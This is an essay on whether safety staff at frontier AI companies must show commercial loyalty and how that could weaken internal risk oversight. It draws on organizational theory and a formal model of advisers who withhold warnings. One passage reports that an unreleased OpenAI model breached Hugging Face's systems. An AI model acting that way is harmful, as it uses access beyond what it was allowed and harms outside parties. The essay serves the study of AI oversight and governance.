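# How safety-minded people in AI companies signal loyalty and what that costs oversight

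## Safety staff, internal oversight and loyalty signals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each employs safety staff to work out how a new system could do serious harm and what might prevent it. A bad finding can delay a product the company wants to sell, and the executives who receive the finding also control the safety staff's salaries, staffing and access to the models. Safety staff therefore need executives to trust them, and showing commitment to the company and its products is one way to earn that trust. People disagree about whether safety staff face pressure to show this commitment and whether such pressure weakens oversight. It might even improve oversight, since executives may listen more closely to a warning from a colleague whose commitment they don't doubt.

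A *safety advocate* here means any employee who presses for caution about the risks of the company's AI, whatever their job title. The *internal risk function* is the set of teams, committees and procedures that assess danger and can delay, change or stop a product or a training run. The two overlap only in part, because a product engineer can be a safety advocate and a risk committee member can keep quiet about risks.

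### Who does the checking

Safety work covers several different jobs. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) distinguished preparedness staff, who measure dangerous capabilities, from researchers who try to make systems follow human intent reliably. Its platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, act against violators and pass what they learn back to the other groups.

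The company pays all of its safety staff, and it pays the most senior well. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. That person's work would directly inform decisions about whether and how to release models, so the person assessing the danger of a launch would also profit from the company's success.

Most of these companies have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out what the company will test for and how it will respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists features that recur across them: a timetable for evaluations, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external accountability. It also notes that each policy is unique. The details that matter for loyalty are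 who appoints the people doing the checks and who can overrule them.

### From test result to launch at OpenAI

The governing document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it needs them even during development.

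Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks on the system by human experts. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they performed in testing and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing, or release on other terms. It commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This makes some consideration for the product part of the job, though it would be a stretch to call it a loyalty requirement, since any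 sensible safety office would try to avoid waste.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Executives can also decide without the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The same person who makes the final decision appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI justifies by the need for both fresh perspectives and continuity. An executive who found a member difficult could let the term run out instead of dismissing them.

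The group still has some power. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster. It also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, and any employee can report a suspected violation. Colleagues may therefore find out if an executive overrules the group.

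OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice. The framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations as one input. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee those risks.

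Below the committee, safety staff report through the ordinary management hierarchy. Since July 2026, the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the same outlet that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

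A process like this did stop some work in August 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, and the need for stronger safeguards.

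Those sacrifices are evidence that risk findings at OpenAI affect what the company does. They are weaker evidence that the people who produce the findings are independent. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, and outside scrutiny was intense, so executives may have wanted a pause anyway. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. If executives did want the pause, it is little evidence of what happens when they don't want one.

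### The board above the executives

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports from executives and review their decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions if necessary. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member of the committee when OpenAI set it up (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist (*An update on our safety & security practices*, OpenAI, 2024).

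In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave Paul Christiano a seat on its board and on the safety committee, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit in the same field and later evaluated AI models for the US government.

The distinction matters because the two boards are mostly the same people. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, and an agreement with California's attorney general obliged the Foundation to find the second. The two are Kolter and Christiano. To its credit, the safety committee includes both of these directors, who have no duty to the company's investors. But the full board, which would have to reverse an executive's decision, is mostly people who have both duties.

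In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would also evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and disputes. Although these assessors don't need promotions from OpenAI, they depend on it for continued access.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

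Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The officer is an employee, and Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, was also a founder of the company. Employees can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps elect the board that oversees the executives.

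Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no comparable nonprofit or trust above it. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, including the 2025 version, internal councils review the plan for any model that reaches a warning level. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Both companies revise these rules often, so the details may have changed. At both, as at OpenAI, the people who assess a model are paid by the company that built it, and senior insiders make the decision. The companies differ more in who oversees those insiders.

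### What counts as a loyalty signal

A *loyalty signal* is an action that requires some sacrifice and lets colleagues and executives infer commitment to the company. The sacrifice makes the action informative. Wearing the company T-shirt shows nothing about commitment because anyone can do it. The kind of loyalty most relevant here is *commercial commitment*, meaning visible support for the company's products, growth and competitive position.

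Helping products ship is probably the most common way to signal loyalty. A safety researcher who spends a month fixing a launch problem gives up a month of other research, and colleagues notice. But people often do this work simply because it is useful. Christiano's early research at OpenAI contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. The method started as alignment research and became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. An outsider could not tell how much of such work was done to show loyalty and how much because it was useful.

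Public optimism somewhat lowers a safety advocate's standing among more worried peers elsewhere, but OpenAI evidently does not demand it of everyone. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, still welcomed him. This is a good counterexample to a blanket rule of optimism, but a limited one, because Christiano is a director, whose career does not depend on the executives he oversees.

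Signing a collective letter ties a person's name to a side, but which side depends on the letter. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding the return of Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing the 2023 letter signals attachment to the company's leadership, while signing the petition doesn't necessarily do so.

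Equity is a poor signal of loyalty when every employee receives it as ordinary pay. Keeping equity that one could sell, or giving it up to be free to speak, is more informative. Keeping disagreement private is the hardest signal for outsiders to read, because an employee who disagrees only in private looks to them like one who agrees. Executives who hear the objection can tell the difference, and may value the discretion.

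None of these acts shows pressure by itself. People also do them because they like their work and believe in it.

### Loyal to what?

Both sides of OpenAI's internal disputes appeal to its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. After the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the mission "has been central to our lives" and urged former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. OpenAI opens its safety frameworks with the same mission and describes deploying highly capable models safely as part of carrying it out.

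Calling someone loyal therefore means little without specifying whether they are loyal to OpenAI or to its mission of benefiting humanity. For some employees, the two loyalties coincide. If a more careless competitor would otherwise lead the field, helping OpenAI win also serves humanity, so concern about safety leads to commercial commitment. The two loyalties conflict when a launch would help the company but endanger the public. A safety advocate who objects to such a launch can look disloyal to a manager while feeling entirely faithful to the mission.

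### The claim, and what else could explain the facts

The worry that loyalty weakens oversight is really a chain of three claims, and each could be false while the others hold:

1. Safety advocates must show commercial commitment before executives trust them with information, promotion or a say in decisions.
2. Showing that commitment changes what advocates say, or changes who remains to say it.
3. The internal risk function is weaker as a result: it misses dangers, finds them late, or fails to get anyone to act.

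Experiments and personnel records can help show whether safety advocates must signal loyalty to be trusted. To test whether advocates change what they say, researchers need to compare their official opinions with the private ones they give in interviews or surveys. Weaker oversight is the hardest effect to establish, because disasters are rare and have many causes. Loyalty might also strengthen oversight, since an advocate who ships the products and holds the equity could then stop a dangerous launch that an outsider could not have stopped.

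If loyalty signals do harm oversight, they can do so in three ways. One is *self-censorship*, which means withholding or softening a warning because of the consequences for the speaker. OpenAI's threshold decisions rest partly on "holistic judgment", which is reasonable given how imperfect the tests are, but it lets an evaluator with a borderline result choose the milder reading.

A *selection effect* is a change in a team's judgment that comes from who is hired, promoted, moved or lost, without anyone changing their mind. For example, an imaginary committee of ten might decide by majority vote whether to stop a launch. One member would stop it at a 1% chance of disaster, the next at 2%, and so on up to 10%. If the chance is 6%, six of the ten vote to stop. If the three most cautious members leave and aren't replaced, only three of the remaining seven vote to stop, and the launch goes ahead.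 Everyone has spoken honestly, so a survey about fear of speaking up would not detect the change.

A *narrowed mandate* leaves the risk team in place but lets it examine only questions that do not threaten the product. For instance, the team might still study how criminals could misuse a model, while nobody asks it whether the company should train the next one. The narrowing tends to show up in job descriptions and organization charts. Protecting people who speak up would do almost nothing to prevent it, though it would help against self-censorship.

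Ordinary turnover is one of several more mundane possible explanations for all of this. The Next Web, citing a count by Business Insider, reported that 12 executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, including the chief revenue officer and a former finance chief. We can learn little from a series of safety departures without comparing it with departures from the rest of the company.

Real breaches of confidentiality are another possible explanation for the dismissals. A company with unreleased models and security holes to hide has good reason to dismiss people who share secrets, whatever their views on risk. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking and say they followed the norms of the time. If confidentiality is the true motive, we would expect the company to punish enthusiasts for its products just as harshly for similar breaches.

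Executives may also honestly disagree about the risk. Christiano calls his forecast of when AI will automate AI research extremely uncertain, and a chief executive who overrules a warning may have weighed the same limited evidence differently. If so, there should be some sign that the executive answered the warning with reasons, and the person who gave it should not have been penalized.

Efficient reorganization is another possible explanation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, The Next Web reported. People working on the models may not read warnings from a separate team. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less leverage to block a product. The Astra pause came after the July merger, which fits Chen's account better than the critics' account,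 but it is a single case under unusual pressure.

These explanations and the worry about loyalty can both be true. A manager may dismiss someone for a genuine breach and be glad of the excuse, and an employee may leave for a better salary after a year of being ignored.

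## Sociological theories of loyalty and dissent in organizations

Economists, sociologists and psychologists were studying loyalty and dissent in organizations decades before the first AI company was founded. They disagree about whether winning the trust of those in charge is a good way to influence them later. Some think patience brings influence, and others think the chance to use it rarely comes.

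An imaginary case helps to compare these theories. A safety lead at an AI company thinks a model due for launch in two weeks needs another month of testing. The executives trust her, partly because she has helped with earlier launches. Objecting would lose her some of that trust, and she expects the next model to be more dangerous. She can object now, or stay quiet to keep their trust for the next launch.

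### How loyalty keeps people inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how the leaders of firms, associations and states learn that something is going wrong. Unhappy customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or try to change the organization from within, which he called *voice*. Voice ranges from a quiet word with a manager to a mass protest.

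Exit often removes the people who would have used voice best. Hirschman argued that when a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. A safety team could lose its most worried members in the same way, leaving those who remain less worried on average.

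Loyalty makes it painful to leave an organization, so a loyal member stays after a less attached colleague would have gone. Staying gives her a reason to seek influence and gives her attempts time to work. Hirschman thought loyalty did the most good where it looks least rational, when a very similar organization is available. AI companies fit this description quite well, because their safety researchers can often find similar work at a competitor and, without some attachment, might move at the first disappointment.

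But voice depends on the possibility of exit. Executives who are sure that the safety lead will never resign can ignore her with little risk. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as something that leaders can prevent by choosing a better policy, and voice as a way for members to claim a share of the gains when nobody leaves. On those assumptions, a member who would never leave has little to bargain with. Loyalty is therefore useful only if it delays exit without ruling it out. Hirschman also allowed for members so attached to the organization that they don't notice its decline and so have nothing to voice.

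Leaving is even harder when an organization's output affects everyone, members or not. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and may believe that the policy will get worse without him. This reason for staying grows stronger as the policy worsens. Hirschman recognized that opportunists could use the same reasoning as an excuse to stay. The reasoning applies especially strongly to a safety lead at an AI company, who would be no safer from a dangerous model after resigning.

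Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had treated it mainly as a cost in time, effort and sometimes money. In a later article with the same title, he discussed situations in which that cost becomes a benefit. Someone who joined an AI company to argue for caution may find the arguing rewarding in itself. She would then need less loyalty to speak up than the original theory assumes.

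### The official dissenter

Leaders can also let someone speak and then carry on as before. Hirschman took his main example of this from James C. Thomson Jr., an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), Thomson asked how able and well-meaning officials had taken the United States into a disastrous war, and what had become of the officials who doubted it.

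Part of Thomson's answer was what he called the domestication of dissenters, which arose because the doubters wanted to stay in the group and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to speak as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he felt dignified and accepted when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

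Hirschman argued that dissenters like Ball lose power because they become predictable. Colleagues who know what Ball will say can discount it before he says it. Executives learn nothing about a particular launch from a safety lead who objects to every launch, but they have a reason to look harder if she objects to only one in ten. This favors saving objections, though it applies much more to advice than to votes. Ball could only advise, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Christiano is also a well-known pessimist, but his vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board counts even if the other directors can predict it.

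Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left before the autumn of 1966. A tolerated dissenter can slow a policy without changing its direction, an effect that is hard to see from outside.

Thomson also noticed that the White House used its doubters for public relations, because they were the best people to calm other doubters. One senior colleague, with about a decade's experience of Indochina, spent three-quarters of his time drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergy and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. A safety lead who spent her weeks reassuring journalists and regulators would be in much the same position, and her reputation for caution would make a launch easier.

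### The effectiveness trap

Ball at least spoke. Thomson's term for what kept others quiet was the *effectiveness trap*, and it works in steps:

1. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, which Thomson described as a mysterious mix of training, style and connections. The most ominous thing colleagues can whisper is "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness."
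2. Fighting the prevailing policy puts that reputation at risk, so the official has to choose his occasions.
3. On the issue in front of him, silence preserves his influence for a later issue.
4. When the later issue arrives, he faces the same choice and has the same reason to keep quiet.
5. Resigning in protest looks even worse than speaking, because he would give up his remaining chance to prevent a few bad things. American officials also had no seat in a parliament to go back to, from which they could have continued the argument.

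Each step is fairly sensible, but the reasoning includes no point at which the official should stop waiting. We would therefore expect him to stay silent even as his standing grows. Thomson did report that some of the most senior officials, men with wealth, fame and a secure place in history, stayed silent for fear of losing their connection with power.

While the doubters wait, the policy gets harder to change. Thomson argued that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that each further decision increases the stake. An argument might have persuaded a self-confident leader early on, but to accept it later he would have to admit to a series of mistakes.

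The opposition had already thinned before anyone faced the trap. In the 1940s, American diplomats had reported frankly from China, and Senate committees later attacked them for it. The memory discouraged frank reporting from Vietnam. This is a *chilling effect*, in which those who remain keep quiet because of what they saw happen to someone else. Selection also reduced dissent, as "can-do guys" replaced the increasingly pessimistic experts. In the summer of 1964, Johnson explicitly asked his advisers to lay out every option on Vietnam, which should have made dissent much less risky than usual. According to Thomson, they still converged on bombing the North and set it beside two options that nobody could take seriously.

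Thomson relied on his own memory as a participant, and wrote after he had left about a policy he thought calamitous. He did not compare Vietnam with bad policies that patient insiders managed to stop, which would leave fewer traces. His essay is therefore good evidence that the trap exists, but not of how often waiting ends this way.

### Pressure from colleagues and managers

Thomson's official decides not to say what he thinks. The psychologist Irving Janis believed a group could also change what its members think. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he studied foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. He used the word *groupthink* for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically.

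The process starts when members of a group value belonging to it, hear few outside opinions and know what their leader prefers. A member with a doubt sees that nobody else is objecting and concludes that her doubt is probably mistaken or too minor to raise. Her silence makes the group look unanimous to the next person with a doubt. If someone does object, other members pressure him to go along, and some take it upon themselves to shield the leader from disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy took the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger aside, told him that the president had made up his mind, and asked him to stop pressing his objections.

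Suppose ten people attend the safety lead's launch meeting and four of them privately want the extra month. The chief executive opens by praising the launch plan. If each of the four waits for someone else to speak, each may leave thinking she was the only one. None of them kept quiet to save her standing for the next launch, so more standing might not have helped, but a different procedure could have. Janis advised leaders to withhold their own preferences at first, ask every member to criticize the plan, and hold a second meeting to air any remaining doubts. He also recommended appointing a devil's advocate. Ball's experience casts some doubt on that advice, although Janis recognized that the role could become a token one.

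Janis knew how the failures he studied had ended when he chose them, which makes it easy to find signs of groupthink in them. But he also compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He accepted that members of a close group sometimes find it easier to disagree because they feel secure.

The sociologist Robert Jackall found the pressure for loyalty in the relationship between managers and their bosses. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), he interviewed and observed managers at large American corporations. They told him that above a certain level, nearly everyone is competent and it is hard to say who deserves credit for a result. Promotion therefore depends largely on a manager's superiors. A subordinate protects the boss from embarrassment, follows the boss's lead and never goes over the boss's head. In return for this loyalty, which is to the boss rather than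 the company, the boss protects and promotes the subordinate.

An accountant whom Jackall called Brady found serious irregularities in his company's finances, reported them and lost his job. When Jackall described the case to other managers, many blamed Brady for not understanding how organizations work.

On Jackall's account, a safety lead's prospects depend on whom her objection would embarrass. Objecting to a launch is disloyal if her own manager promised the date, even if the company would be better off with a delay, but her manager may be delighted if a rival division promised it. She may also lose her standing when her manager leaves or is moved, which matters at companies that reorganize often. OpenAI's safety teams got a new reporting line as recently as July 2026. People who are good at sensing what the boss wants rise fastest, and they may never have felt much urge to object. But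 Jackall studied ordinary corporations in the 1980s, and few of his managers had joined for the sake of a mission. Safety researchers who joined for one may care less about what their boss wants.

### Conforming first and dissenting later

The social psychologist Edwin Hollander took a more hopeful view of conformity in his 1958 article *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*. He proposed that group members build up credit with one another by meeting expectations and contributing to the group's work. *Idiosyncrasy credit* is how far a member can depart from the others' expectations before they punish or reject her. Each departure uses up some of it, and a member who runs out loses her place.

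In this theory, it matters a great deal whether people conform before they dissent. The same proposal might ruin a newcomer's standing but succeed if a veteran makes it. Hollander used this to explain why leaders seem to conform to a group's norms and yet also change them. They conform first and innovate later. Colleagues also come to expect initiative from people of high standing, so they no longer see some of their dissent as a departure from the norms.

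Psychologists have since tested the theory in the laboratory. Even if it is correct, the safety lead can't know how much credit she has, because it exists only in other people's minds. The theory also explains why someone with plenty of credit can dissent, but doesn't show that she still will.

In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) used interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience to describe *tempered radicals*, people who are committed to their employer and also to a cause that may conflict with its culture. A safety advocate who believes in the company and fears its product fits this description well. Meyerson and Scully intended "tempered" to mean both moderated and toughened, as steel is toughened by tempering.

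Tempered radicals work largely through *small wins*, concrete changes of moderate importance that attract allies and lower resistance to the next proposal. Meyerson and Scully gave examples in an undated summary for practitioners, the Center for Gender in Organizations' *Tempered Radicalism*. In one, a research institute in the Netherlands asked the only woman on its professional staff to write up the annual meeting for the third year running, a tedious job that no man in her cohort had ever had to do. She said that her research left her no time, offered to chair a session instead, and suggested that one of the newly hired men might learn something from taking the notes. In another, a marketing executive who disliked her company's advertising rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in a different department before raising it, and the company withdrew several campaigns. Neither cause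 closely resembles catastrophic risk. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tempered Radicals* (2004) describes a slightly closer case, employees who push their companies "little by little" toward social responsibility.

The safety lead could try the same approach. She might ask for a one-week test of the capability that worries her most, instead of demanding a month. She might also find an engineer who shares the worry and get the company to repeat the test before every later launch. She would learn how the executives react before she risked anything larger. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, notes this diagnostic use of small wins, but also that they are slow and that people who take whatever opportunities come up can lose sight of the big problem. The safety lead could win ten extra tests, for example, and never get to ask whether the company should train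 the next model.

Meyerson and Scully were less sure than Hollander that conformity helps. Their summary describes a woman wondering whether to lobby for on-site child care now, and perhaps lose a promotion, or to wait until she is senior. *Tempered Radicalism Revisited* (Bell, Meyerson and colleagues, 2001) describes the more general dilemma that people risk "selling out" if they wait, but may never rise high enough to make deeper changes if they don't.

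Some evidence suggests that waiting changes people. The summary for the Center for Gender in Organizations concedes that White women, who may get more invitations to become insiders, may become less likely to use that position for change once they have it. Similarly, on their first reading of the life stories of 100 Black and White women, Bell and colleagues found that the Black women often described their efforts to change their workplaces, while the White women said comparatively little about wanting change. But the four researchers later reconsidered what that silence meant. The same pattern would also appear if the White women had wanted less change from the start.

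Even people who like the idea of tempered radicalism disagree about whether it brings change. In *Tempered radicalism* (le Vaul-Grimwood, Naik and colleagues, 2023), five academics at a Scottish university examined their own careers. One worried that tempering would help to keep things as they were. Others replied that open radicals soon end up on the margins, where they change nothing. The five also noted that people may grow more cautious as they rise, because they have more to lose, or may stop seeing the problem. They left open whether senior academics with secure jobs are any bolder. Glessmer showed similar caution in the post praising Meyerson and Scully's article, cutting a long paragraph about personal experience as an insider pressing for change to avoid risking that hard-won insider status.

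### This launch or the next one

A numerical example shows where Hollander and Thomson disagree. Suppose the safety lead can make only one serious objection. If she objects now, she has a 30% chance of getting the extra month. If she helps with this launch and objects to the next one, she has a 50% chance of succeeding. Suppose also that the two launches are equally dangerous and that a successful objection removes the danger. Waiting is then better only if she is more than 60% likely to actually object next time, because 60% of 50% is 30%.

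Hollander's theory gives a reason to believe her chance of success would rise from 30% to 50%. Thomson doubts the 60%. He could accept everything Hollander says about credit and still think she will find a reason to keep quiet next time. Her manager might also leave before then, or the company might move her to another team, and either would make waiting less attractive.

If the next model is twice as dangerous, the required probability falls to 30%, and waiting looks much better. But if every model is more dangerous than the one before, the same calculation will favor waiting at every later launch too. Rising stakes therefore make the effectiveness trap worse. This is a problem for safety advocates at AI companies, many of whom expect each generation of models to be more dangerous than the last.

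She could make herself more likely to object by writing down in advance which test results would lead her to object, and giving a colleague a copy. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do something similar for the whole company by defining what should count as a reason to stop before the results arrive, though borderline results still require judgment.

### Observations that would separate the theories

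The best test would follow the same people as their standing grows. Before each launch review, every member of a safety team would write and seal a private estimate of the risk. Researchers would then compare the estimates with what each person said in the meeting. If Hollander is right about how people use their credit, those who gain standing should voice more of their private worries, and executives should act on more of what they hear. If Thomson is right, the gap between private worry and open objection should persist or grow, even among the most senior.

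Comparing senior and junior staff at a single moment would not show whether people become quieter as they rise. A company that promotes only quiet people, as Jackall would expect, would have quiet senior staff even if nobody had changed. Researchers would also have to count changes that staff won before the review meeting. A tempered radical who had already persuaded colleagues to add an extra test might stay silent at the review because she had nothing left to object to.

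People's private estimates might also fall as they rise in the company. This could happen because they absorb the company's outlook or because they learn something reassuring about the models. Estimates from outside assessors who have seen the same evidence would help distinguish the two explanations. If only the insiders' estimates fall, absorption is more likely.

Janis's theory would be easier to check. A company could collect written votes before the discussion at some launch reviews and after it at others. If many more people vote for delay when they vote before the discussion, group pressure is probably keeping them quiet. The time to test Jackall's theory is when a manager changes, because a safety lead whose influence came from her boss should then suddenly lose it.

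OpenAI already keeps a record of its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so adding sealed estimates would take each member only a few minutes per launch. Members would give honest estimates only if they were confident that no executive would ever open them.

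## A formal model of why honest advisers hold back warnings

Thomson's officials had careers and friendships to protect, but in *Political Correctness* (2001) the economist Stephen Morris showed that an adviser may withhold a true warning even if she cares only about good decisions and has the same goals as her listener. This can happen if the listener suspects her of bias and she wants him to listen to her next time.

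One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favored better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If she said so, she would look soft, and policymakers would discount her advice on everything else, so she had a reason to recommend the opposite of what she believed. A safety lead who asks for a delay may have the same problem if executives suspect she would ask for one whatever the tests showed.

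### One launch, step by step

In the model, an adviser and a decision maker face two decisions in a row. With an AI launch as the decision, each round goes like this:

1. The AI system is either dangerous (ω = 1) or safe (ω = 0), with equal probability.
2. The adviser sees a private signal, such as her reading of the test results. It is right with probability γ, which is more than one half and less than one.
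3. She sends a message, either a warning or "safe". Either message is free to send, and nobody can check what she saw.
4. The executive decides how far to restrict the launch, on a scale *a* from 0 to 1. His loss is (a − ω)², so his best choice is to set *a* equal to the probability he puts on danger.
5. Everyone learns the truth, and the executive revises his opinion of the adviser.

With probability λ the adviser is honest, meaning that she shares the executive's aims, though she may still misreport. Otherwise she is biased and wants as much restriction as possible, whatever the truth. The executive doesn't know which type she is, so λ is also her standing with him.

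In the second and final round, neither type of adviser has a reason to protect her standing, so an honest adviser reports what she saw and a biased one always warns. The executive gives a warning more weight when the adviser's standing is higher. Both types therefore want to enter the second round with high standing, though neither values it for its own sake.

Now suppose that honest advisers also tell the truth in the first round. Biased advisers warn whenever they see danger, and with probability ν they warn when they see none. If an adviser warns and the danger turns out to be real, Bayes' rule gives her new standing:

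λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν])

The numerator is the chance that she is honest and saw the danger. The denominator adds the chance that she is biased and warned, with or without seeing it. Because ν is above zero, the result is lower than λ, so her standing falls even though she told the truth and her warning proved correct. If she says "safe", her standing becomes λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)), which is higher than λ even if she turns out to be wrong.

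Biased advisers can't escape this by warning only as often as honest ones. A warning would then do no harm to anyone's standing, and they would go back to warning all the time. Morris proved that warnings lower standing in every equilibrium where messages carry any information. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.)

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't estimates for a real company. There are 1,000 launches, half of them dangerous, and each has its own adviser. Of the advisers, 700 are honest and read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The other 300 are alarmists, who always warn.

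The honest advisers give 350 warnings, of which 280 are right. The alarmists give 300, of which 150 are right. When an executive hears a warning, the chance that his adviser is honest drops from 70% to 54%, because honest advisers give only 350 of the 650 warnings. If the adviser says "safe", the chance rises to 100%, because alarmists never say that.

Her warning also persuades him less than it should. Only 430 of the 650 warnings are right, so he puts the chance of danger at 66%. He would put it at 80% if he were sure she was honest.

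After a warning, the adviser's standing is 65% if the danger turns out to be real and 32% if it doesn't. But a company that stops a launch may never find out whether the model was dangerous. The adviser's standing then stays at 54%, so even if she was right, she doesn't regain the part of her standing that confirmation would have restored.

If both launches matter equally, an honest adviser in this example would not hide what she saw. Saying "safe" would cut the executive's belief in danger to 20% when her own is 80%, and she would gain only a somewhat more persuasive warning next time. Under Morris's formulas, she does better by misreporting only if the second decision matters at least about 22 times as much as the first, or 19 times if the truth never comes out after a stopped launch. The wish to be heard later is therefore a fairly weak reason for silence on its own, unless the adviser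 expects much more dangerous models soon. An adviser who also fears for her promotion or her access to the models has more to lose from giving a warning. The result about the first round holds whatever her reason for caring about her standing.

### How warnings can lose all their meaning

Suppose the future does matter enough, and some honest advisers who see danger start to say "safe". The same 1,000 launches then look like this:

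| Honest advisers who report the danger they see | Adviser's standing after a warning | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 66% | 20% |
| Half | 37% | 61% | 40% |
| None | 0% | 50% | 50% |

As honest advisers go quiet, a larger share of the remaining warnings comes from alarmists, so each warning does more damage to the adviser who gives it. Wrongly saying "safe" also does less immediate harm, because the executive no longer finds that answer very reassuring. Both changes push the remaining honest advisers toward silence. In the last row, the executive learns nothing about the danger from either message.

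Unlike the alarmists in the example, Morris's biased advisers also stop giving warnings once nobody believes them. The executive then learns nothing about the danger or the adviser from what anyone says. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Paradoxically, honest advisers end up in it because they care more about proving that they are honest.

Babbling, where the adviser's message carries no information, is certain only when the present decision is unimportant enough compared with later ones. Morris finds this somewhat reassuring, since the information is lost when it is worth least. That reassurance is limited at an AI company, because a launch can be dangerous in absolute terms and still matter little compared with the launches its safety staff expect in two years.

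Executives may still benefit from judging their advisers. A biased adviser may exaggerate less because she fears for her standing, which Morris calls the discipline effect. The executive also learns whom to trust, which is the sorting effect. But honest advisers withhold some warnings from him, and any of these three effects can be the largest.

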